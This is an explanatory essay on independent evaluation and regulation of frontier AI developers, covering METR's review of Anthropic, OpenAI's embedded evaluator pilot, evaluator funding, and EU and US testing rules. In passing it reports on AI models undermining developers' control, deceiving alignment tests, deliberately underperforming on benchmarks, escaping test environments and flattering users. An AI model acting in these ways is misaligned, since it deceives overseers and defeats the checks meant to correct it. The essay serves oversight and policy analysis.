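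METR had more access to Anthropic in its next review. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked at the company to assess whether its August risk report was right about the danger and how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw data on training, computing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews.

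In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger is high. METR published them on 5 November, almost four months after the date they applied to. A review published that late can improve the next decision but can't stop a release that has already happened.

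METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, also with much uncertainty. METR's estimate of the rate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published because METR's access let it include unreleased models. METR also saw informal staff polls in which some employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

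METR's main measure covered tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may have overstated the real improvement. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the confidential evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement.

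Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending the redactions on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show competitors how to speed up too. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. His safety argument is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. A second reviewer with access to the unredacted report could check METR's reasoning without revealing the material to competitors.

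### What evaluators asked for and what they got

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Within a week, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Many signatories could expect more work if companies agreed, but the conditions would also restrict evaluators, for instance by barring payment that depends on their findings.

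Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. As written, these terms are clearly better than those of the August review, under which Anthropic could redact anything non-public.

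METR is the only evaluator with that much access. Anthropic plans three tiers. In the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Needing permission to publish can also compromise an evaluator's independence, even if it holds no equity, because the company can stop it from publishing.

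OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will study whether the company's alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

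Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of those requests and OpenAI's answers. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report.

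The table compares the two programmes with four of the Forum's five conditions.

| The Forum's condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control what they write | METR does; SecureBio needs permission to publish | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI approves its embedded staff |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part | METR and SecureBio, with work by Accenture's AI business at an early stage | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
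| Evaluators publish their methods, terms and findings, with limited redactions | METR can challenge narrow redactions in public | Transluce can explain the effect of redactions, but can't report on internal-only models |
| Access matches that of senior employees doing similar work | Roughly, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, records and staff |

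The remaining condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. In its announcement, Transluce describes how it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board's safety committee, but doesn't mention such protection.

Critics objected mainly to limits on assessors' access to OpenAI's staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't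 be enough*, 2026).

Apollo Research also has difficulty publishing what it learns in conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which require Apollo Research to either establish the point independently or get OpenAI to attest to it formally. This rule protects OpenAI from mistakes and gossip, but it also means that an employee's warning may never reach the public if the only evidence is the employee's word. Apollo Research can still disclose that OpenAI refused to attest.

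More access to staff can make auditors less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need people more than documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worried that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise them. Rotating the embedded auditors and having colleagues who never worked on site review their conclusions could reduce this risk.

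### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

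The researchers say that the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

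OpenAI has not made the details public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November it named METR as one of its four assessors. They also feared that colleagues would become more reluctant to speak to outsiders, which is harder to check. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it. In its letter, the Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators. Employees who answer an evaluator's questions need similar protection, along with written rules about what they may share.

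### Money and people

Financial auditors can overlook problems when they need the client's money. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the comparison to warn about evaluation organisations, many of which are small enough for one AI company's contracts to matter a great deal. Evaluators may also hold shares in a former employer or hope to work for the company they are reviewing.

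Reviewers are less dependent on a developer if they refuse its payment. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. METR took none for its review of Anthropic's research, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny. Reviewers who refuse payment need another source of money for salaries, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

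One proposal is for AI companies to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. At 2025 spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, a leading company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million a year. If one evaluator cost $500,000 a year, $50 million would pay for 100, compared with the six METR has at Anthropic. The fund would stop companies from rewarding lenient evaluators with more work, but only if the companies didn't control it.

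More funding can't immediately produce more qualified reviewers. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. The field currently relies on a few organisations. METR, for example, reviews both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect the assessment of both.

The Hugging Face investigation had too little time and too few people. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents'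 output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. More access would not have helped the investigators much without more people to read the records.

### Flexible assessment or formal audit

The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers should fit each outside assessment to the model, the danger and the assessor's skills. A limited check may be enough for a model far below every danger threshold, while a model near a threshold may also need new tests. Few organisations can do this work, and they have no common technical standards, so under a uniform rule they could spend their time on the wrong models. Full replication is also expensive and may expose secrets.

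Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check safety claims across the whole company, including its internal use of AI and its security. Standard terms would prevent a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, as already happens with laboratories, and a separate body could discipline those who do poor work. A company would find this system harder to manipulate, although it could become a box-ticking exercise, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could benefit from a market for audits, just as the Forum's members benefit from choosing their own assessments.

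The two proposals agree more on how to conduct a review than on who controls it. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their tests and change the scope as problems emerge. But under the Forum's approach, the developer decides when an outside assessment would be useful. This is a problem near a threshold, because the developer's own test determines how close the model appears to be. If weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless, the developer will order the lightest review even though the model needs a thorough one.

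A company could avoid this by fixing the events that trigger a review, such as a new flagship model or a serious incident, and leaving the methods to the reviewer. It would also have to plan for how long reviews take. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and few developers would willingly accept that delay for every release. Reviewers could study the company's staffing, records and decision-making throughout the year, and check each model's tests in the weeks before its launch.

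## Laws, penalties and the power to stop a release

An outside reviewer can tell a company that its evidence is weak, but only the company or a government can hold back the release. A law on safety testing can require a company to run an evaluation, disclose it, show that it is valid, and withhold the system if it fails the evaluation. A company can meet the first two requirements by running a bad test and reporting it honestly.

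| Rules | Run an evaluation | Disclose it | Show that it is valid | Withhold release after a failure | Who enforces, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Yes | To the European Commission | Partly: methods must reflect the state of the art | Not stated | The Commission, with fines, restrictions, withdrawal or recall |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | To the Commission, with a public summary where necessary | Yes | Yes, by the company's own criteria | No penalty of its own, but the Commission enforces the Act behind it |
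| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes | In technical records and instructions for users | Partly: the company must set metrics and thresholds beforehand | Yes, if the system breaks the Act's requirements | Mostly national authorities, with fines, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 | As the company's own framework provides | In published summaries | No | Only if the framework promises it | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
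| US agencies' own high-impact AI | Yes | Mainly within government | Partly: tests must reflect expected real-world results | Yes, unless a senior official grants a waiver | The agencies themselves, overseen by the White House budget office |

### Europe's rules for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the company must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and attack it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The article doesn't mention outside evaluators or expressly forbid the release of a model that does badly.

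The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, goes further on both points. Signing it is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties in Article 55 whether or not they sign. A company may use the Code to show that it complies until official European standards replace it. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

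The Code's text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

- *Internal validity* means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. A company might show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the model never trained on the questions.
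- *External validity* means that the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company might show this by documenting how the test differs from real use.
- *Reproducibility* means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

In their 2024 proposal for an EU taskforce, Paskov and colleagues asked for the same three properties and for portability, meaning that other organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment. They also included construct validity, or how well the test suits the claim based on it, in external validity. The Code's definition leaves out construct validity, although the Code separately requires methods that are appropriate for the risk. The omission matters because a test can produce reproducible scores while measuring the wrong thing.

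The Code is stricter about elicitation. Testers must be at least as good at it as the attackers in the risk scenario, and must minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They must also have enough time, which the Code suggests means at least 20 business days for most risks. Qualified outsiders must run evaluations too, with two exceptions. That explains why Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, calls outside testing an obligation, although NPR found that the Act only recommends it.

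Before testing, the company divides each major risk into measurable tiers, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company explains its decision in a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. All 20 reports in *Audit Cards* lacked this expiry condition. The company must update the report if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its tests. The Code therefore covers much of what belongs in a validation file, but not a maximum chance of a false pass, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, or separate results for each language or user group.

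### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and under Article 92 of the Act it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can request that a company reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores such a request can be fined.

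Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently and give it a hearing. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell companies to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and representatives in the EU, but it doesn't name Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. If a company's tests are poor but nothing shows that its model is dangerous, the Commission can fine the company for breaking the Act, but its power to order better tests is less clear. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated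 concern". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power more broadly, as a power to make companies comply with their obligations. A court may eventually have to settle the question.

The Commission doesn't approve models before release. Under the Code, the company delivers its report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim report has explained why the risks are acceptable. The flattering GPT-4o update was released and withdrawn in less than a week, so on this timetable a regulator might not have finished reading the report before the harm was done.

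### The Commission's first questions

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical talks and to use its formal powers if the talks fall short. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

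On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from their test environments. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

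At that point the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first questions, and Virkkunen said a formal investigation was a possible next step. None of these accounts mentions the Commission rejecting an evaluation as invalid. Until it publicly accepts or rejects one, companies can only guess how much evidence of external validity it expects.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These rules come closer to validation for purpose because each system has an intended use. The company must set metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit this use, then test the system against them. It must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, describe how well the system works for particular groups of people.

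These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The rules that most clearly require a threshold to be set in advance are therefore not yet in force. Once they apply, most companies will assess their own compliance, and national authorities will usually step in only after a system is on the market.

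Because of this difference in timing, in 2026 a company can sell a hiring tool built on an advanced model without meeting the Act's testing duties for high-risk systems. The model's developer already has to evaluate the model for catastrophic risks, but those evaluations wouldn't reveal whether the hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants.

### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The bill would also have required outside audits and created a state board to oversee the models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

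Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other provisions that the legislature dropped, including annual audits, safety requirements before training begins, and penalties tied to the cost of computing. The final law mainly requires developers to publish information. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new advanced model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

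Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk. To win a case over a poor evaluation, the attorney general would have to show that the company broke its own framework or misled the public. If a framework promises to "assess biological risk using appropriate benchmarks" and the company uses a benchmark whose answer key is 15% wrong, the company could argue that it has kept its promise. The same test would be much easier to challenge if the framework had promised an audited key and a named threshold, so the law gives companies a reason to make their promises vague.

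Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California might enforce the law only in egregious cases. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its concern is reasonable because a published summary can look sound even when the underlying records are flawed.

Two California bills from 2025 were meant to supply the missing checks. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. An injured person could then have lost a case because of a certifier's tests, so the quality of those tests would have been very important. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. Registration would help customers identify auditors, but it wouldn't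 show that the auditors' tests are valid.

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework could approve a bad test that the company ran correctly, so the audits will be much more useful if auditors can also question whether the framework's tests suit their purpose.

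### Federal rules and the White House accord

The US federal government's firmest testing rule applies to its own agencies. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and prepare plans that reflect expected real-world results. If the agency can't see the supplier's code, it must test the system another way, such as by sending it questions and checking the answers.

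If a system doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but has to give written reasons and report the waiver to the budget office. The agency judges its own evidence, and the rule carries no fines. The rule also covers only the government's own use, so a model that fails an agency's test can still be sold to everyone else.

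The main federal instrument for developers is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

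### Claims that companies couldn't support

American authorities have had more success with older laws against deceptive advertising. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision Technologies of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and created variants of them. Under the settlement, IntelliVision may not make claims about accuracy or bias unless competent and reliable testing supports them.

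The Texas attorney general reached a similar settlement with Pieces Technologies in September 2024. The company sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures if it advertises them.

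The advertised rate would be very hard to prove. If errors are independent, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would require qualified reviewers to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A hospital that knew this could have asked how many summaries the company had checked.

No AI law required either company to test its product. Each case began with a specific public claim, and the authorities asked for the evidence behind it, which is close to what measurement specialists mean by validation. But this kind of enforcement comes after the product is on sale, and a company can avoid it by making vague claims or none. Neither settlement required other companies to find out whether their systems are safe.

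### Promises that companies can rewrite

A developer's own framework can require it to hold back a dangerous model, which most American laws do not, but the developer can change the framework. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after publicly acknowledging the change.

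The argument for such exceptions is serious. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the public may face the same danger with fewer careful people at the frontier. But the argument applies most often when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to accept weak evidence. The exceptions also make safety test results matter less, because the same score can lead to a pause one year and a release the next, depending on what a rival has done.

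Anthropic delayed training and paused releases in November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge. A company may therefore do more than it has promised, but customers and regulators can't count on a pause that depends on managers' judgement at the time.

California's SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework enforceable. The developer can still rewrite the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The Code of Practice is firmer, since a company that signs it promises to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with no exception for what competitors do. However, the company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, and it can leave the Code if it shows the Commission another way of complying.

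### Obeying the rules with a weak test

A developer that wants to launch quickly in Europe could obey the letter of the Code and still avoid an outside evaluation by classing its new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. The new model must not score meaningfully higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks, and there must be no known reason to think it more dangerous. This comparison will miss an increase in ability if the new model deliberately underperforms or the benchmark has a ceiling like that of the single-answer virology test. The older model may never have had a full assessment either, because the Code accepts as a reference a model that was on the market before the Code was published, if the company knows it well and has no reason to think it unsafe.

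A developer that can't claim this exemption may still rely on its own tests if it searches for qualified outside evaluators and finds none, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. Few organisations can do these evaluations, so this exception may apply quite often.

A developer could meet the requirement for external validity mainly with paperwork. The Code suggests documenting how a test differs from the real world, but listing the differences doesn't show that the result still holds despite them. For example, a developer could truthfully report that its test used single messages in English, while attackers hold long conversations in many languages, and still treat the low score as reassuring.

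The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the judge scored 10% of the answers wrongly, five samples would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including at least one of the errors. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it needs a reason to suspect a problem and someone with time to read them.

Each of these shortcuts might fail if the AI Office looked closely, since under the Code companies are to interpret its measures in light of their purpose. Such scrutiny depends heavily on the office's staff. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, its lead drafters called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and for much higher pay to attract technical experts. They pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited people from leading developers even though it had no regulation to enforce.

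In California, a developer needs fewer shortcuts to rely on a weak test. It has probably complied with the law if it describes the test in its framework, runs it as described, publishes an accurate summary and makes no false claims.

### Should validation be compulsory?

Singer and colleagues say lawmakers face an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may come to harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose the evidence, so that the state can learn from it and write better rules. California's expert advisers called this approach "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer's co-authors include people who have since moved to Anthropic and to the California office that receives incident reports, so the approach has support among both AI companies and regulators.

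Flexibility matters most for test methods. Paskov and colleagues warn that a rigid standard could hold back better evaluations. A broad law could also catch too many companies. The Code's drafters assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 developers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Validating all of them to the highest standard would take experts away from examining the most dangerous models.

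Competitive pressure can also weaken voluntary standards, and better methods won't fix that. Virkkunen sees a clear danger that companies under this pressure will sell products they haven't tested enough (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The competitor exceptions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks support her concern, because both companies expect that they could change their own requirements in response to a rival. A rule that binds every developer removes that reason for lowering the standard, at least in the countries that enforce it.

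Disclosure alone won't remove the need to trust AI developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that governments need independent ways to verify an industry's claims, citing tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available evidence. SB 53 adopted the report's slogan, "trust but verify", but requires no outside verification, so for now Californians mostly have to trust what developers disclose.

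Lawmakers can make validation compulsory without prescribing a test, by requiring the developer to convince someone with the power to block the release that its evaluation is valid. The developer could still choose its methods, but it could no longer decide, after seeing the score and a rival's launch date, that weaker evidence is enough.

A regulator that can stop a release will sometimes make mistakes. It may block a useful system because it misunderstands the evidence, or delay a safer model by months. It may also be tempted to keep asking for more tests, since people blame regulators more for a disaster than for a delay. Lawmakers could limit this harm by setting the regulator a deadline, letting developers appeal, and requiring approval before release only where a later recall would be useless, as with downloadable models that could help someone make a weapon. For systems that a company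 can switch off, Europe's approach of intervening after release is easier to defend, provided the European Commission has enough experts to notice a weak evaluation early enough to act on it.
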